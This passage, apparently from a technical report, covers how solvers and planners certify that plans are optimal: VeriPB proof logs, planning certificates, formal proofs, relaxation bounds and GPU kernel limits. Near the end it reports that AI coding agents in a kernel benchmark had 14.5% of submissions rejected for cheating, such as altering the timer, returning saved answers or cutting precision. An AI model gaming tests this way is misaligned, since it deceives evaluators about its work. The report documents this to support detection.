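VeriPB is a proof format, with its own checker, for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions. Each decision is a variable equal to 0 or 1, and each constraint is a linear inequality. The checker can add constraints, multiply them, and divide them with rounding. When the solver finds a plan, it logs the plan, and the checker adds the constraint that any further plan must be strictly better. If the log later reaches the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, the last plan was optimal. Dold and colleagues use the same kind of proof in their certificates for sequences of actions.

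Solvers also add constraints that exclude some valid plans but leave at least one optimal plan, and these are harder to certify. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an airline that has three aircraft, with costs of 4, 2 and 1, and needs to fly at least two. A solver might add a constraint that excludes the pairs costing 6 and 5. Both pairs are valid, so adding and rounding constraints can't justify excluding them. VeriPB instead lets the solver supply a substitution that turns every excluded plan into a cheaper valid one. In this example, rotating the roles of the aircraft turns the pair costing 6 into the pair costing 5, and that into the pair costing 3. The checker confirms that the substitution always lowers the cost, so the constraint can't remove every optimal plan.

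In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025, for AAAI 2026), Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts added VeriPB logging to MaxCDCL, a leading MaxSAT solver. A MaxSAT problem asks for the lowest-cost set of yes-or-no decisions that obeys a list of logical rules. In one of their examples, the best plan so far costs 7. One decision forces the plan to include at least one of two items, costing 3 and 5, and another forces it to include at least one of two other items, costing 5 and 6. Any plan with both decisions costs at least 3 + 5 = 8, so the solver can abandon that case. The log records the two forced choices and a short series of additions and divisions, from which the checker derives that no plan costing less than 7 contains both decisions.

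### Wrong answers

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the commercial solver Gurobi, which rounds its numbers for speed, wrongly reported optimality on four problems. A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic also gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors but not programming errors, and the paper cites a slowdown by a factor of 8.1 for exact solving.

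A proof log can expose a bug even when the final answer is correct, because the checker stops at the first step that doesn't follow. Developers can therefore test a solver without knowing the right answer. The annual competition for solvers of pure yes-or-no logic problems has required proof logs in its main tracks for several years.

Checkers have bugs too. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) thanks a colleague for fixing one in the VeriPB checker. One response is CakePB, a checker for these proofs that its developers formally proved correct. Szeider's PBLean brings VeriPB proofs into Lean, a language in which a small core program checks mathematical proofs. Szeider proved once that the PBLean checker is sound, and it then runs as compiled code, so users must also trust Lean's compiler. PBLean can also prove that the inequalities describe the original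 problem correctly, which makes the result a theorem about packing vans, not just about the inequalities.

### Did the checker do less work?

The extra work for the solver is usually modest. Logging added 10.7% to the solving time for Ihalainen and colleagues. For MaxCDCL the median was 19%, although a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. Certificates roughly doubled the work in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), which used SCIP to settle a question about families of sets. The time needed for checking varies far more:

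| Problem | Proof checker | Checking time compared with solving |
|---|---|---|
| Tour of 85,900 cities | Special-purpose program | about 1/2,100 |
| Families of sets | VIPR | about 1/21 |
| Hitting sets (Ihalainen and colleagues) | VeriPB | 5.9 times as long |
| MaxSAT (Vandesande and colleagues) | VeriPB | 43 times as long (median) |
| 101-point network (Szeider) | CakePB | less than 1/29 |
| 101-point network (Szeider) | PBLean | 7 times as long |

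For MaxSAT, the checker was allowed more computing time than the solver, ten hours rather than one, yet it finished only 485 of 695 proofs. Vandesande and colleagues consider this too slow for practical use. Checking is slow partly because the solver often logs a new constraint without the steps that justify it, and the checker has to rediscover them. The team suggests that the solver also log hints, so that the checker doesn't have to search. The unexplained rules in the 85,900-city certificate caused a similar delay.

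The last two rows are for the same problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. The solver took 29 seconds and produced a proof of about 63,000 lines. CakePB checked the proof in under a second, while PBLean took 200 seconds, so the choice of checker alone can determine whether checking is faster than solving.

A proof can also be too large to check. For the problem about families of sets, earlier researchers had estimated that a certificate from one continuous run would exceed a terabyte, which was more than the checker could handle. The 2026 study split the problem into 38 parts, produced a certificate for each, and checked them all in 33 minutes.

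A checker can be much simpler than the solver, even if it is slow. A modern integer-programming solver has several hundred thousand lines of code, while the core of PBLean and its checker have about 3,400. This greatly helps a user who has a fast computer but no expertise, though a user with only a laptop may not be able to finish the check.

### Proofs in terms of roads

A person could in principle read a VIPR certificate, but its long lists of inequalities don't resemble a road map. *Paths, Proofs, and Perfection* (Sidorov, de Almeida Correia and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof system for shortest-path problems with extra conditions, such as a fuel limit or a required stop. The proof tracks two sets, the places and roads that a better route must use and those it may use. Each step enlarges the first set or shrinks the second.

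In one example, the proposed route has length 13. One place is at least 11 from the start and at least 3 from the finish, so any route through it has length at least 14, and the proof removes it. Another place is the only connection between two parts of the map, so every route must include it. When no such step applies, the proof splits into two cases, routes that use a particular place or road and routes that don't. The proof system is sound, and it is complete because in the worst case a proof can check every route.

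Sidorov and colleagues tested the system on real road networks averaging about 218 places. They kept only problems that a conventional method could solve within 60 seconds, and compared the number of leaves in the system's proof with the number in the conventional method's VIPR certificate. The system found proofs for 96% of the problems with required stops and 92% of those with resource limits such as fuel. For problems with required stops that had a valid route, the system's proof was smaller 73% of the time. It gave no improvement on problems with resource limits, because the conventional method usually needed at most one level of splitting. The researchers measured proof size but did not test how long people took to check the proofs or whether they found them easier to follow.

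## Can a planner prove that no cheaper sequence of actions exists?

A table of distances proves that a route is the shortest if the checker can go through the map road by road. A sequence of actions is also a route, from one state of the world to another, and each action is a road with a cost. But a system with 60 on-off switches has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ states, too many to list in a table, so a proof has to cover large sets of states at once.

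### States, actions and goals

Classical planning is the branch of automated planning in which every action has a predictable effect and the planner has complete information about the current state. In STRIPS, its standard notation, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and each action makes some facts true and others false. The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state.

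Suppose a lift is at floor 1 of a three-storey building. Ann is waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and Bob is waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 2. The lift can move to any other floor, a waiting passenger can board, and a passenger can leave at their destination. Each action costs 1. One plan takes seven actions: go to floor 2, let Ann board, go to floor 3, let Ann leave, let Bob board, go to floor 2, and let Bob leave.

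A validator such as VAL can replay this plan and confirm that both passengers arrive. But it examines only the states the plan passes through, and a cheaper plan would pass through others. It would also accept a plan that first sent the lift up and down ten times. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) point out in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* that even a formally verified validator has this limit.

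*Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) presents a logic in which every verified plan is also an executable program, with a soundness proof in the proof assistant Agda. The proofs for individual plans certify that a plan is valid, not that it is optimal, so the term "proof-carrying plan" can mislead here.

The International Planning Competition has had a track for optimal planners since 2004, so its organisers need to know the minimum plan costs. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) reports that the organisers computed these costs in advance, using generous time limits and solvers written for one type of problem, or proved lower bounds on paper. Neither method works for types of problem that aren't known in advance.

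### A* and admissible heuristics

Many optimal planners use A*, a search method guided by an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. This estimate, called a heuristic, is admissible if it never exceeds the true minimum. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a heuristic for lifts that counts 2 for each waiting passenger, who must still board and leave, and 1 for each passenger aboard. It adds 1 for each floor where someone must still board or leave, except the lift's current floor. For Ann and Bob this gives 4 + 2 = 6. The true minimum is 7, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice.

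For each state it reaches, A* adds the cost so far, *g*, to the estimate of the remaining cost, *h*. It always continues from the state with the lowest total. In the example, five states have a total of 6:

- the start
- the lift empty at floor 2
- the lift empty at floor 3
- the lift at floor 2 with Ann aboard
- the lift at floor 3 with Bob aboard

Every action from these five states leads either to another of the five or to one of four states with a total of at least 7. Therefore no plan can reach the goal in six actions, and the plan with seven actions is optimal.

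This argument fails if the heuristic overestimates, because A* might then never expand a state that lies on a cheaper plan. A common way to prove that a heuristic is admissible is to show that it is zero in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Any plan from a state must then cost at least that state's estimate, because the estimate falls to zero along the plan and each action lowers it by at most its own cost. These are the same inequalities as for the table of distances, except that a formula gives the values.

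### Bounds on sets of states

To guard against bugs in planners, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson designed a proof system with certificates that an independent program can check. Its central statements have the form "from every state in this set, reaching the goal costs at least *x*".

The main rule looks one action ahead. In one example, a non-goal state has two available actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 2 more. The other costs 4 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 5 more. Every plan from the first state therefore costs at least min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8. The rule also works for sets of states, with actions grouped by cost. Under simpler rules, for example, every set has a lower bound of 0, and a subset inherits the bound of the larger set.

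Suppose that three lights are off and each has a switch that costs 1 to press. The proof has three steps:

1. If at least one light is off, the goal costs at least 1, because this isn't a goal state.
2. If at least two are off, any action leaves at least one off, so the goal costs at least 2.
3. If all three are off, any action leaves at least two off, so the goal costs at least 3.

For *n* lights, the proof has *n* steps, even though its sets cover all but one of the 2ⁿ states. The checker must confirm that the rules apply and that the sets contain one another as the proof requires. It can do this efficiently if the certificate describes the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact flowcharts of yes-or-no questions.

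The proof system is sound and complete. The general proof of completeness groups states by their true remaining cost, which is rarely known for every state, so in practice the planner builds its certificate from the search it has already done. If the plan costs *C* and the search reached a state at a cost of *g*, the certificate must show that reaching the goal from that state costs at least *C* − *g*. If the search expanded the state, meaning that it generated all the state's successors, this follows from the one-action rule. Otherwise, the heuristic must supply a proof of its estimate. In the lift example, the rule covers the five states with a total of 6, and the heuristic must supply proofs for the other four.

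Mugdan and colleagues showed how to do this for the heuristic hmax, which is computed by assuming that actions never make a fact false and that achieving several facts costs no more than achieving the most expensive one. Both assumptions can only lower the estimate, so hmax is admissible. However, the certificate needs a separate proof for each state the search left unexpanded because of its estimate.

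### Turning an optimal plan into an impossible task

An alternative approach uses existing certificates for tasks with no solution. If a plan costs *C*, a translator rewrites the task to allow only plans that cost at most *C* − 1. If the rewritten task has no solution, the original plan is optimal. This works with any planner that can certify unsolvability, and the checker needs only the cost of the original plan, not details of how the planner found it.

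But the rewritten task can be far harder than the original. With 20 lights, A* using LM-cut, a stronger heuristic that gives the exact remaining cost in this case, finds the optimal plan after expanding 20 states. With a budget of 19, the same search has to expand 2²⁰ − 1 − 20 = 1,048,555 states. LM-cut also ignores the facts that actions make false. The translator records spending by making the old amount false and the new amount true, so LM-cut treats the old amount as still available and the budget as never running out. The search detects a dead end only when 19 lights are on and no action is possible.

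Dold and colleagues also object that the translator creates a separate fact for each possible cost, so a plan with a cost of one million needs a million extra facts, although the number has only seven digits. The certificate also doesn't cover the translation, so a bug there would go unnoticed.

### How many plans passed the check?

Mugdan and colleagues added both methods to Fast Downward, a popular planner, and tested them on tasks from past competitions. For the proof system, the planner used either hmax or blind search, which uses no heuristic. For the budget method, it found plans with LM-cut and then tried to certify the rewritten tasks with hmax or with merge-and-shrink, a more informative heuristic. The budget method handled only tasks in which every action costs 1.

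| Tasks | Method | Solved without certificate | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,190 with equal action costs | Proof system, blind search | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| | Proof system, hmax | 448 | 380 | 324 |
| | Budget, hmax | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| | Budget, merge-and-shrink | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| 637 with varying action costs | Proof system, blind search | 287 | 248 | 243 |
| | Proof system, hmax | 345 | 272 | 234 |

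The checker found no false claims of optimality. Every failure to certify or verify a plan came from a limit on time or memory.

Writing certificates with the proof system made the planner about ten times slower on average. The budget method with hmax often took at least a hundred times as long as finding the plan alone. It also certified only 292 of its 549 plans, even though it had a separate time allowance for the certificate.

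Across both groups of tasks, hmax solved 793 and blind search solved 700, but only 558 of the hmax plans passed the check, compared with 607 for blind search. A heuristic saves work by letting the planner skip states, but the certificate then has to justify each skip, so the stronger planner produced fewer verified plans in this experiment.

The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the checker had four hours, but the checker still ran out of time on 72 of the 652 hmax certificates and out of memory on another 22. The time limits don't show how long a typical check took. Checking time grew at a manageable rate with the size of the certificate, but certificates can be very large because they record so much of the search. The experiment gives little reason to think that a checker with much less computing power than the planner could use them on hard tasks.

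### A property that every cheaper plan would break

Dold and colleagues base their certificate on a property of state-cost pairs, where each pair consists of a state and the amount spent so far. For a plan that costs *B*, the certificate must prove three things:

1. The property holds for the initial state with nothing spent.
2. If it holds before an action, it holds afterwards, with the action's cost added to the amount spent.
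3. It doesn't hold for any goal state with less than *B* spent.

No plan can be cheaper than *B*. The property would hold at the start of such a plan and after every action, but the plan would end in a goal state where the property can't hold.

For the lights, a suitable property is that the amount spent is at least the number of lights that are on. Both numbers start at zero, and pressing a switch adds 1 to the amount spent and turns on at most one light. When all *n* lights are on, the amount spent is therefore at least *n*. The same inequality gives this bound for any number of lights.

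VeriPB, the checker for proofs about yes-or-no decisions, can check all three proofs. The encoding describes the state and the total cost before and after a single action, so it doesn't grow with the length of the plan. It also writes the cost in binary, so a cost of a million needs about 20 variables instead of a million. The verifier confirms that the encoding matches the original task, whereas the budget method leaves its translation unchecked.

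With A*, the planner builds a long property from its search, usually one less neat than the property for the lights. This property covers each expanded state, combined with any amount at least as large as the search spent to reach it. The heuristic contributes a separate property, with its own proofs, for unexpanded states. *B* isn't known until the search ends, so the planner writes placeholders in the log and defines them afterwards.

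The paper shows how to do this for hmax and for pattern databases. To build a pattern database, a planner ignores all but a few variables, solves the smaller problem from every state and stores the results in a table. Without Bob, for instance, the lift problem takes four actions, so the full problem takes at least four. Planners compute these tables backwards from the goal, and Dold and colleagues argue that the 2023 proof system has no clear way to certify them without repeating much of this work for each state. In their format, the main proofs about the table are written once and apply to every state, and each state needs a short extra step.

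Neither system yet covers cost partitioning, which Dold and colleagues describe as perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. With 20 lights, hmax gives an estimate of only 1, because each light costs 1 and hmax takes the largest cost. A planner can instead make a separate estimate for each light and add them up to get 20, since no switch counts towards two lights. Cost partitioning extends this to actions that help with several parts of a goal, by dividing each action's cost among the estimates. Dold and colleagues expect their format to handle it, because VeriPB can reason about sums, but leave this to future work.

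They prove that producing certificates slows A* by at most a constant factor with either heuristic, but they report no experiments, so the factor could be 2 or 200. They also prove that checking takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. This doesn't guarantee that checking will be faster than planning, as VeriPB's slow checks of MaxSAT proofs showed.

### A formal proof written largely by AI

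Dold and colleagues proved their results on paper. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) translated their theory into Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step. Language models wrote much of the formalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the part up to the soundness theorem with Traytel steering them, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with little intervention. Isabelle applies the same checks whoever writes a proof, so a reader mainly needs to check that the definitions and theorem statements match those in Dold and colleagues' paper.

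The soundness theorem states that if a certificate for the bound *B* is valid, every plan costs at least *B*. Further theorems show that a completed A* search with hmax or a pattern database provides a valid certificate. Traytel also applies the theory to a task with one fact and one action, switching on a light. This guards against contradictory assumptions, under which the theorems would hold trivially and prove nothing.

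The Isabelle formalisation accepts certain steps whenever they logically follow, whereas VeriPB accepts them only if a simple mechanical procedure can confirm them. This doesn't weaken the soundness theorem, because VeriPB is stricter and so accepts fewer proofs. But it means the formalisation can't establish how long the proofs are, so the claim of a constant-factor slowdown still depends on the argument on paper.

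### Proving the planner correct instead

Another approach is to prove once that the planner always returns optimal plans. Behnke and colleagues wrote A* in Lean and proved that it finds a cheapest path whenever its heuristic is admissible. As far as they know, this is the first complete formal proof of A*'s correctness. They also formalised several heuristics, including hmax and pattern databases, as well as a form of cost partitioning. They have not yet verified the software that reads a task and converts it into the form the search uses.

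LeanPlan combines a search of this kind with heuristics written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For each type of task, such as operating lifts or stacking blocks, the model writes a heuristic and a proof that it is admissible, and Lean checks the proof. This took an average of 70 minutes and cost about $17 per type of task. The planner can then use the heuristic on new tasks of the same type without another proof.

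Before each search, LeanPlan checks that the task satisfies the proof's assumptions, for example, that no block has two others directly on top of it. These checks rejected three of 1,170 test tasks. They also exposed an error in a competition's training data, where a tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it.

LeanPlan solved 348 of the test tasks within five minutes each. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that uses cost partitioning, solved 272 with its recommended method. Pereira and colleagues therefore obtained machine-checked guarantees from a strong planner. But the guarantees depend on some software that has not been proved correct, including Lean's compiler and the program that reads the task. They also apply only to tasks in which every action costs 1.

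However, LeanPlan's guarantee applies to the program, not the individual plan. Someone who receives only a plan can't tell whether LeanPlan produced it. To get the guarantee, they would have to run the search themselves, which may take as much computing power as the planner used.

A proven heuristic can still help a checker with little computing power, because its value at the initial state is a lower bound on plan cost that needs no search. If Ann and Bob both wanted to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the lift formula would give 6, so a plan with six actions would be provably optimal. In the original example the formula also gives 6, but the optimal plan has seven actions, so the formula alone cannot rule out a six-action plan.

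## What does a bound that falls short of the plan's cost tell the checker?

In the robot example, letting each robot take its lowest-cost task gave a bound of 16, 1 less than the cost of the optimal plan. From that bound alone, a checker can't tell whether the plan costs 1 more than necessary or the bound is 1 too low.

The checker can try another relaxation, which gives each task to the robot with the lowest cost for it, even if one robot ends up with several. Task 1 then costs 3, task 2 costs 5 and task 3 costs 9, for a total of 17. This bound equals the plan's cost, so the plan is optimal, and the earlier gap of 1 arose because the first bound was too low. Both bounds are valid for any cost table, so the checker can calculate both and keep the higher one.

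Most problems have no relaxation that is both this easy to solve and this tight. When a gap remains between the bound and the plan's cost, how much the checker can infer about the plan depends on how tight the bound usually is.

### Tours

The standard quick bound for a travelling salesman problem is the Held–Karp bound, named after Michael Held and Richard Karp, who published a practical way to approximate it in 1970. It uses the same relaxation as the proof for the 85,900-city tour, but its only extra rule is that a tour must enter and leave every group of cities.

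Suppose a night guard must visit six rooms, three on each of two floors, and return to the start. Walking between rooms on the same floor takes 2 minutes. Each upstairs room has a staircase to the room directly below, which takes 1 minute, and any other change of floor takes 3. We can prove a lower bound on the guard's total walking time by drawing a ring half a minute wide around each room, and another around each pair of rooms joined by a staircase. The guard must cross each of the nine rings at least twice, once going in and once going out, which takes at least 9 × 2 × ½ = 9 minutes. No walking time is counted twice, because a staircase takes 1 minute and crosses two rings, while every other walk takes at least 2 minutes and crosses four.

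The quickest round takes 10 minutes. With at most two staircases, the guard needs at least four longer walks, so the total is at least 2 + 8 = 10. With all three, the guard must change floors a fourth time to get back to the start, so the total is at least 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10. The relaxation allows a total of exactly 9 minutes because it can use all three staircases and half of each corridor. A checker that relied on it would suspect that an optimal plan wastes a minute.

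The bound is usually much closer to the optimal length than this. *Asymptotic Experimental Analysis for the Held-Karp Traveling Salesman Bound* (Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg, 1996) found that optimal tours averaged less than 0.8% above the bound for many kinds of randomly generated map, and were almost always less than 2% above it for a library of real problems. A tour 1% above the bound is therefore probably close to optimal, and one 10% above it probably isn't. Neither conclusion is proven, because the bound is far looser on some maps.

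### Robots that share a map

In multi-agent path finding, several robots must reach their destinations without colliding, and the cost is often the sum of their travel times. The simplest bound is the sum of the robots' shortest path lengths, ignoring collisions.

Suppose two robots must swap ends in a corridor five squares long, with a passing bay beside the middle square. Each would need 4 steps alone, so the bound is 8. The valid plan with the fewest steps in total takes 11, because one robot spends two extra steps entering and leaving the bay, and the other waits one step to let it get there. If something blocked the bay, no valid plan would exist, but the bound would still be 8.

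The checker can raise the bound by solving small groups of robots exactly. If a warehouse had ten such corridors, each with its own two robots, solving the pairs would raise the bound from 80 to 110. When one robot belongs to several pairs, the checker can't add up the extra costs, because a single wait may resolve more than one conflict. The bound therefore tends to be close to the optimal cost when robots rarely meet and further below it in crowded spaces, where it would be most useful to know whether a better plan exists.

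### Trajectories among obstacles

A drone follows a continuous curve and can pass each obstacle on more than one side. A solver that improves one curve little by little may get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. In *Semidefinite Relaxations for Collision-Free Motion Planning*, Graesdal, Amice and colleagues (2026) study relaxations that avoid this problem for a point-sized robot moving among spherical obstacles. The cost is a squared quantity, such as speed or acceleration, added up along the curve.

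The curve is a polynomial whose coefficients form a matrix Γ. Its cost and its distance from each obstacle depend on products of those coefficients, which appear in the matrix ΓᵀΓ. The relaxation replaces ΓᵀΓ with a separate matrix, *X*. In the exact problem, *X* − ΓᵀΓ must be zero, but the relaxation requires only that it be positive semidefinite, the matrix equivalent of being nonnegative. The relaxed problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at an inferior solution. The minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the cost of the real trajectory.

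Graesdal and colleagues prove that the relaxation is equivalent to letting the robot move in extra dimensions. For a robot on a flat floor, each disc-shaped obstacle becomes a ball, and the robot may fly over it. The bound is exact if and only if flying doesn't allow a shorter path. If overlapping discs form a long wall, for example, the real robot has to go round the end while the relaxed one can fly over the middle, so the bound is too low.

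They tested the method on random problems with 15 obstacles in three dimensions and 30 in five. In 91% of the problems where either the bound was exact or the best conventional solver succeeded, both happened and the costs matched. The relaxation therefore tends to be exact on problems where a conventional solver also finds the best path. It is still useful on those problems because the conventional solver can't show that its path is the best. The bound covers only curves with the chosen polynomial degree and number of segments, so a different kind of curve could have a lower cost.

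Stronger relaxations also introduce variables for products of more coefficients, which makes them larger and slower to solve. In *Fast and Certifiable Trajectory Optimization*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one on five tasks, including landing a vehicle and backing up a car, and certified each trajectory as within 1% of the optimum. Their solver, which runs on graphics processors, took seconds or minutes, while others took minutes or hours, or ran out of memory.

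*A Fast Semidefinite Convex Relaxation for Optimal Control Problems With Spatio-Temporal Constraints* (2026) also reports gaps below 1% in most cases for trajectories with timing requirements, such as passing a given point at a given moment. A conventional solver then starts from the relaxed trajectory, so one calculation helps produce both the plan and the bound.

### Prices from a neural network

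Electricity grid operators decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. In the United States, they solve this problem, called economic dispatch, every five minutes. The grid changes slowly, so each problem resembles earlier ones, and a neural network can learn to predict good plans. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports such a network with an average optimality gap of 0.33% on a grid with 30,000 nodes.

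An average says little about any one plan. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, point to earlier tests in which networks had average gaps under 1% but worst-case gaps above 100%, on the same kinds of input that they had trained on. Their hybrid solver checks every prediction separately:

1. One network predicts each station's output. A repair step then scales the outputs up or down, within the stations' limits, until they match demand.
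2. A second network predicts some of the prices, and a formula calculates the rest so that together they prove a lower bound.
3. The program subtracts the bound from the plan's cost and divides the difference by the bound.
4. If the result is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the plan. Otherwise, an exact solver takes over.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. Station A can supply up to 60 megawatts at $10 each, and station B can supply up to 100 at $30 each. The best plan takes 60 megawatts from A and 40 from B and costs $1,800. The first network proposes 59 from A and 41 from B, which costs $1,820, and the second predicts an electricity price of $29.50 per megawatt.

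At that price, the electricity is worth $2,950. A could make a profit of at most 60 × $19.50 = $1,170, and B would make a loss, so its largest possible profit is zero. The bound is $2,950 − $1,170 = $1,780. The plan costs $40 more than the bound, or 2.2%, so a user with a 2% tolerance gets the exact solver. The plan was only 1.1% too expensive, because $20 of the difference was waste and $20 was slack in the bound.

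The checker doesn't have to trust the second network because poor prices only weaken the bound, as with the surcharges in the robot auction. At any price, a valid plan's cost equals the value of the electricity minus the stations' profits. The formula subtracts the largest possible profits, so the bound can't exceed that cost. For example, a price of $25 gives a bound of $1,600, and a price of $40 gives $1,200. Bad prices can make the exact solver run unnecessarily, but they can't get an expensive plan approved. The same method handles prices for the power-line limits in real grids.

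Klamkin and colleagues tested the hybrid on 240,000 new problems for each of three grids based on the European network. The table shows how many times faster it was than the exact solver, which they assumed could share its work perfectly among 24 processors:

| Grid | Exact solver alone | Speed-up at 0.5% tolerance | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 nodes | 91 seconds | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
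| 2,869 nodes | 200 seconds | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 nodes | 711 seconds | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

At a tolerance of 1%, the hybrid needed about 0.77 seconds for the largest grid. The networks alone took 0.64 seconds, so the exact solver must have run only briefly. The speed-up drops sharply at 0.5%, partly because training ignored any gap already below 1%. Networks trained to make every gap as small as possible gave speed-ups of 82 to 168 at 0.5%, but at 1% they were slower than the networks in the table.

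The speed-ups exclude training, which took 28 to 70 minutes. That is longer than the exact solver needed for all 240,000 problems, so by these figures the networks save time only after about 6 to 19 batches of that size. This suits grid operators, who run simulations of this kind continually.

### Narrower intervals that are sometimes wrong

The optimum is certain to lie between the lower bound and the plan's cost, but that interval may be too wide to be useful. A solver often finds a near-optimal plan early and spends most of its remaining time raising the bound. *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to narrow the interval by accepting a known rate of error.

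Conformal prediction uses a calibration set, here past problems with known optima. Suppose that in 90% of them the optimum was between 0.2% and 0.6% above the lower bound. If the bound for a new problem is 100, the checker predicts an optimum between 100.2 and 100.6, with about a 90% chance of being right. It can then discard any part of that range above the plan's cost without increasing the error rate, because the optimum can't exceed that cost.

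Li and colleagues measure each end of the interval from either the lower bound or the plan's cost. They try all four combinations and keep the one with the shortest intervals on average. Choosing after seeing the calibration data slightly weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 calibration problems and a target of 90%, the proven minimum is about 89%. Their tests used economic dispatch again, with widths given as a percentage of the optimal cost:

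| Grid | Certain interval | 90% interval | Intervals containing the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 nodes | 0.410% | 0.187% | 90.3% |
| 118 nodes | 0.281% | 0.103% | 90.0% |
| 1,354 nodes | 3.949% | 1.037% | 89.7% |

The 90% is an average over all problems, and the rate for a particular kind of problem can be much lower. In the 5% of problems with the tightest original bounds, the intervals from a simpler version of the method contained the optimum only about half the time. That version shortened every interval by a similar amount, so an interval that was already short could shrink to nothing. Li and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum length and leaving intervals below it unchanged.

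The guarantee also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the calibration set. If an operator calibrates the method in spring and uses it during a heatwave, the true error rate could be far above 10%. Suppose the optimum is now 1% above the lower bound. The checker still predicts an optimum between 100.2 and 100.6, so it wrongly classes an optimal plan that costs 101 as wasteful. The certain interval remains correct because it doesn't depend on past problems.

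The opposite error makes a wasteful plan look better. If the bound of 100 is exact and the plan costs 100.5, the checker predicts an optimum between 100.2 and 100.5. It concludes that the plan wastes at most 0.3, but the actual waste is 0.5. A strategic planner could cause this by supplying loose bounds during calibration and exact ones later.

### Hardware limits

Sometimes physics provides the bound. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Here the kernel is the plan and its running time is the cost. Nobody can list every possible kernel, but each one has to do the necessary arithmetic and move the necessary data. Its running time is therefore at least

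max(arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

NVIDIA's B200 processor, for example, can move 8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that must move 8 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use such limits to score AI-written kernels on 235 problems taken from real AI models. If the limit is *L*, a baseline program takes *B* and the new kernel takes *T*, the score is

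(*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)).

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Speed relative to the baseline can't show how far a kernel is from the limit. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be ten times faster than a standard implementation and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

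In March 2026, the median score of Lin and colleagues' AI agents was 0.732. By 11 November, an Amazon system that directs copies of Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the benchmark's public rankings. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's average scores as 0.823 for single operations, 0.819 for combined operations and 0.910 for low-precision arithmetic. These scores aren't directly comparable with the March median, because Lin and colleagues planned to use their agents' kernels as the new baseline. A score of 0.82 means that the kernel has removed about 78% of the baseline's excess over the limit.

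The remaining gap may be waste in the kernel or slack in the limit. Qu and colleagues found that plain matrix multiplication and complete layers of a neural network were furthest from the limit, but the scores alone don't show that faster kernels exist for them. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that calculates the limits. The simplest limit assumes that the chip has unlimited fast memory. A more realistic limit uses the chip's actual memory size, and it can be higher because a kernel may have to fetch the same data several times. On 100 single-operation problems, a standard implementation took on average 4.3 times as long as the simple limit, but only 1.9 times as long as the more realistic one.

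A higher bound isn't always better. In one example, two matrix multiplications take at least 1.00 microseconds if the processor writes the intermediate result to main memory, but the minimum is 0.82 microseconds if that result stays on the chip. A checker can't use the 1.00 bound for a kernel that combines the two steps, because such a kernel can keep the result on the chip.

No kernel should beat a correct limit, so Lin and colleagues treat a time below it as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. The kernel may be legitimate, because the software calculates the limit for a particular algorithm using only the size of the data, and a kernel that exploits repeated values could be faster. The time may also be the result of cheating. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of their agents' submissions for tricks such as altering the timer or returning a saved answer. They caught these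 with checks other than the limit, including runtime tests and a language model that read the code. The most common trick, calculating with less precision than the problem required, can make a kernel faster without taking its time below the limit.

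## When is proving optimality harder than finding the best plan?

When a lower bound falls short of a plan's cost, a better relaxation may close the gap. For some problems, though, even a planner with an optimal plan and unlimited computing power may be unable to give the checker a short proof that the plan is optimal. Most results of this kind depend partly on conjectures.

### Is there a shorter tour?

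Suppose ten towns lie on two rings, five outer and five inner. A road joins each pair of neighbouring outer towns, and another joins each outer town to the inner town beside it. Roads between the inner towns form a five-pointed star. A journey between two towns takes 1 hour if a road joins them and 2 hours otherwise. A planner proposes a tour that goes round the outer towns, crosses to the inner ones, follows the star and returns to the start. The first nine legs take 1 hour each and the last takes 2, so the tour takes 11 hours.

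A shorter tour would take 10 hours and use a road on every leg. The Held–Karp bound can't rule this out, because the relaxation can use two-thirds of each of the 15 roads, which also takes 10 hours. So the checker has to find out whether a round trip by road through all ten towns exists.

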